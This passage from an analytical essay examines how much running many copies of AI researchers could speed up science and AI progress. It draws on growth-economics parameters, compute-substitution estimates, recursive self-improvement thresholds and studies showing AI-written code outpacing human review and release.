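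They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so an owner may not need to retrain the model. Changing the prompt may help less with programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that a model's programs varied less than the programs it had learned from, and that neither different prompts nor more random sampling solved the problem.

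An owner can also give copies different roles and information, or train several versions separately. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers the sameness of today's copies a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects AI teams eventually to be more varied than human ones, because neural networks are far easier to reshape than brains. Separate training would give up some of the savings from running every copy on one set of weights.

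Sameness matters less when a task is easy to check. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one of 100 copies will succeed 63 percent of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always. The failures waste only computing time if a proof checker or a set of tests can reject them. But more copies help only if their attempts differ. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99 also averages 1 percent, and a thousand copies of it would solve no more than one copy does.

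### Duplicated research

Twice as many car factories can make twice as many cars. Two laboratories that discover the same thing have added only one discovery, and Trammell argues that this is why twice as many researchers need not produce twice as much progress. Economists who study growth often write

progress ∝ N^λ

where N is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. The lower it is, the more of their effort goes to waste.

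| λ | Progress from 100 times as many researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 22 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 10,000 times as many |

Amodei's prediction for biology, 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, requires about a tenfold increase in the rate of progress. With a λ of 0.5, the field would need 100 times as many equally good researchers, which a large population of copies could supply. With a λ of 0.25, it would need 10,000 times as many.

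Speeding up researchers has a different effect from adding more of them. If the same researchers worked 100 times faster, and everything else in the laboratory kept up, they would duplicate each other's work as much as before, so progress would be 100 times as fast whatever the value of λ. A faster researcher can use each result to choose the next experiment, while 100 researchers who start together can't learn from work that nobody has finished. Forecasters who multiply copies by speed treat the two as interchangeable. With a λ of 0.5, a million copies working at five times human speed would make 5,000 times as much progress as one researcher, not 5 million times as much.

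AI researchers could have a higher or lower λ than people. Copies with the same weights may all find the same project attractive, just as Carlini's 16 agents all went after the same bug. But they can share a list of projects and read each other's results immediately. Suppose 100 researchers each independently pick one of 100 equally promising projects. They would cover 63 on average, but all 100 with a shared list. With 1,000 researchers, the list would hardly matter, because even random choices would cover nearly every project. Assigning one researcher to each project would leave 900 who need new ideas to work on.

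Trammell thinks the formula overstates what very large numbers of researchers could achieve, because it implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He argues that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one such technology, and Anthropic's agent teams are another.

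AI research has the same problem. A company can't try every possible model and keep the best, because a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible combinations even if each weight could take only two values. Some steps in an experiment must also wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't necessarily make each one faster.

Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and don't need years of training. After that, progress would depend on how quickly the copies found better ways to work together. His argument is theoretical and doesn't establish whether the ceiling is at a thousand copies or a billion. To find out, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as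 training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

### What research needs besides researchers

Amodei discussed these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compared intelligence to the pilots of an air force, who are little use without aeroplanes, and listed five things that could hold back a country of geniuses:

1. **Slow processes.** Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and so do experiments on them. Building hardware and communicating with people also take time.
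2. **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
4. **Human constraints.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people can be slow to change their habits even when a new technology works well.
5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and there are limits to how densely engineers can pack a chip.

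He expected these limits to matter most at first. Over time, the AIs could find ways around some of them, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. A country of geniuses might therefore have a disappointing first year but still transform medicine within ten years.

Each limit matters more in some fields than in others. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models AI's effect on a field using the share of research tasks it can do, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Extra copies face fewer limits in mathematics, which needs little besides thought and a way to check proofs, than in cancer research, which needs patients and can't go faster than tumours respond to treatment.

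### Researchers and computing power

AI research needs chips for experiments, though it doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. Whether a surge of AI researchers would run short of chips depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A careful researcher may learn from one small test what a careless one learns from ten. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. If it is below 1, what they achieve together levels off as more are added. At 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

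Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at 2.58 from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries during those years. If the companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, computing and employees are probably good substitutes.

But the largest models also grew, so experiments near their size required more and more computing. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations therefore suggest either that researchers can easily replace computing power or that they can't replace it at all, depending on whether the analysis allows for this growth.

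Better data might settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. By that estimate, research would have used nine times as much computing as training, though the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that shifted over the years would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

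A value of σ slightly below 1 would still allow a large speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a calculation equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress by at most a factor of about 30, which would fit a year of progress into 12 days. If researchers and computing count equally in the formula, 100 times as many researchers would produce about 6 times the progress, and a million times as many would produce about 24 times, so most of the copies would add very little.

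### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Copies could start recursive self-improvement by finding algorithms that make the next models more capable. Another report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that full automation would soon provide far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, and so speed up progress even before this loop had any effect. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could keep accelerating progress without any increase in people or chips. In simplified form, it could if

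(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index to estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. With these values, acceleration is self-sustaining only if each one-point rise on the index makes research about 15 percent more productive.

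Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain in productivity is 9 percent for each point of model improvement. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, and a gain of 9 percent per point compounds to about fourfold over that period. At 9 percent, the product of the three factors is about 0.6, so progress would gradually slow if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing. The actual gain may be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high.

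However, this result is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and keeping the others the same would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began running so many agents, which would raise the threshold again. The gain per point also seems to be increasing, so a calculation based on the past two years could soon be out of date.

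Acceleration could also be brief if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two steps each use half the computation needed to train a model, and agents reduce one of them to almost none. The total falls by about half, and further improvements to that step barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to verify, so AI might get much better at optimising algorithms without a similar improvement in the skills that most employers need.

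Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. That is compatible with large gains for individual engineers. By Amdahl's law, if writing code took a fifth of the time needed to produce a research result, making it instant would speed up the research by only 25 percent.

### More code than anyone can use

Software companies show what happens when one stage of production speeds up more than the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently.

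| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so neither can easily replace the other. If the two had equal weight, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 26 percent unless people worked more.

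Releases are an imperfect measure, since one release can contain ten improvements or one. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, with no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Some of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. Users also have limited time, which a million extra programmers wouldn't increase.

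He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that AI accounted for part of this increase, raising each adopter's output by about 46 percent. The gain was 44 percent in code projects started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones.

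The number of pull requests tripled, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It responded by automating much of the review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also commented on far fewer pull requests. The rate at which developers later reversed changes didn't rise, which is mildly encouraging, but this measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

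The company's spending on AI also grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer a month, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. This comparison exaggerates the diminishing returns, because developers were also switching from another AI tool whose cost isn't included, and their pull requests were getting larger. Even so, a firm that uses twenty times as much AI probably won't finish twenty times as much work.

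### Limits that more copies could relax

Review is the easiest of these limits to relax, because copies can also check code. But a reviewer with the same weights as the author may miss the same errors. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, weaker models scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct when the grading model had made the same mistake. Using a different model as the reviewer would help somewhat, and tests that run the code would help more. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm.

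Copies could also improve their own coordination by writing better tools for dividing and combining work. Trammell thinks this kind of progress may determine the overall pace. Such improvements should be easiest in software, where agents can try a new arrangement thousands of times and measure the result.

Computing power is harder to increase. At first, more copies make the shortage worse, because they use chips that could have run experiments. Dean's split for late 2027 gives 6 percent of computing power to running AI researchers and 35 percent to experiments. Doubling the researchers with computing power taken from experiments would reduce the experiments by about a sixth. Over several years, the copies could earn money for more chips and help design better ones, but someone would still have to build the factories and power stations.

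More copies could provide some kinds of data, such as results from simulations and practice tasks for training new models, but they can't calculate the outcome of a particle collision that depends on unknown physics. Institutions also won't trust the copies just because there are more of them, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption. Copies could prepare a drug application overnight, but if every company used them this way, the regulator would have a longer queue.

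The time experiments take will probably remain a limit the longest. Copies could choose better experiments and, with enough equipment, run many at once, so researchers would need fewer rounds. Copies might also invent a quick test that predicts what a five-year trial would show, but researchers would have to check its predictions against the results of five-year trials. They could use old trials for treatments like those already studied, but for an entirely new kind of treatment they might have to wait the five years.
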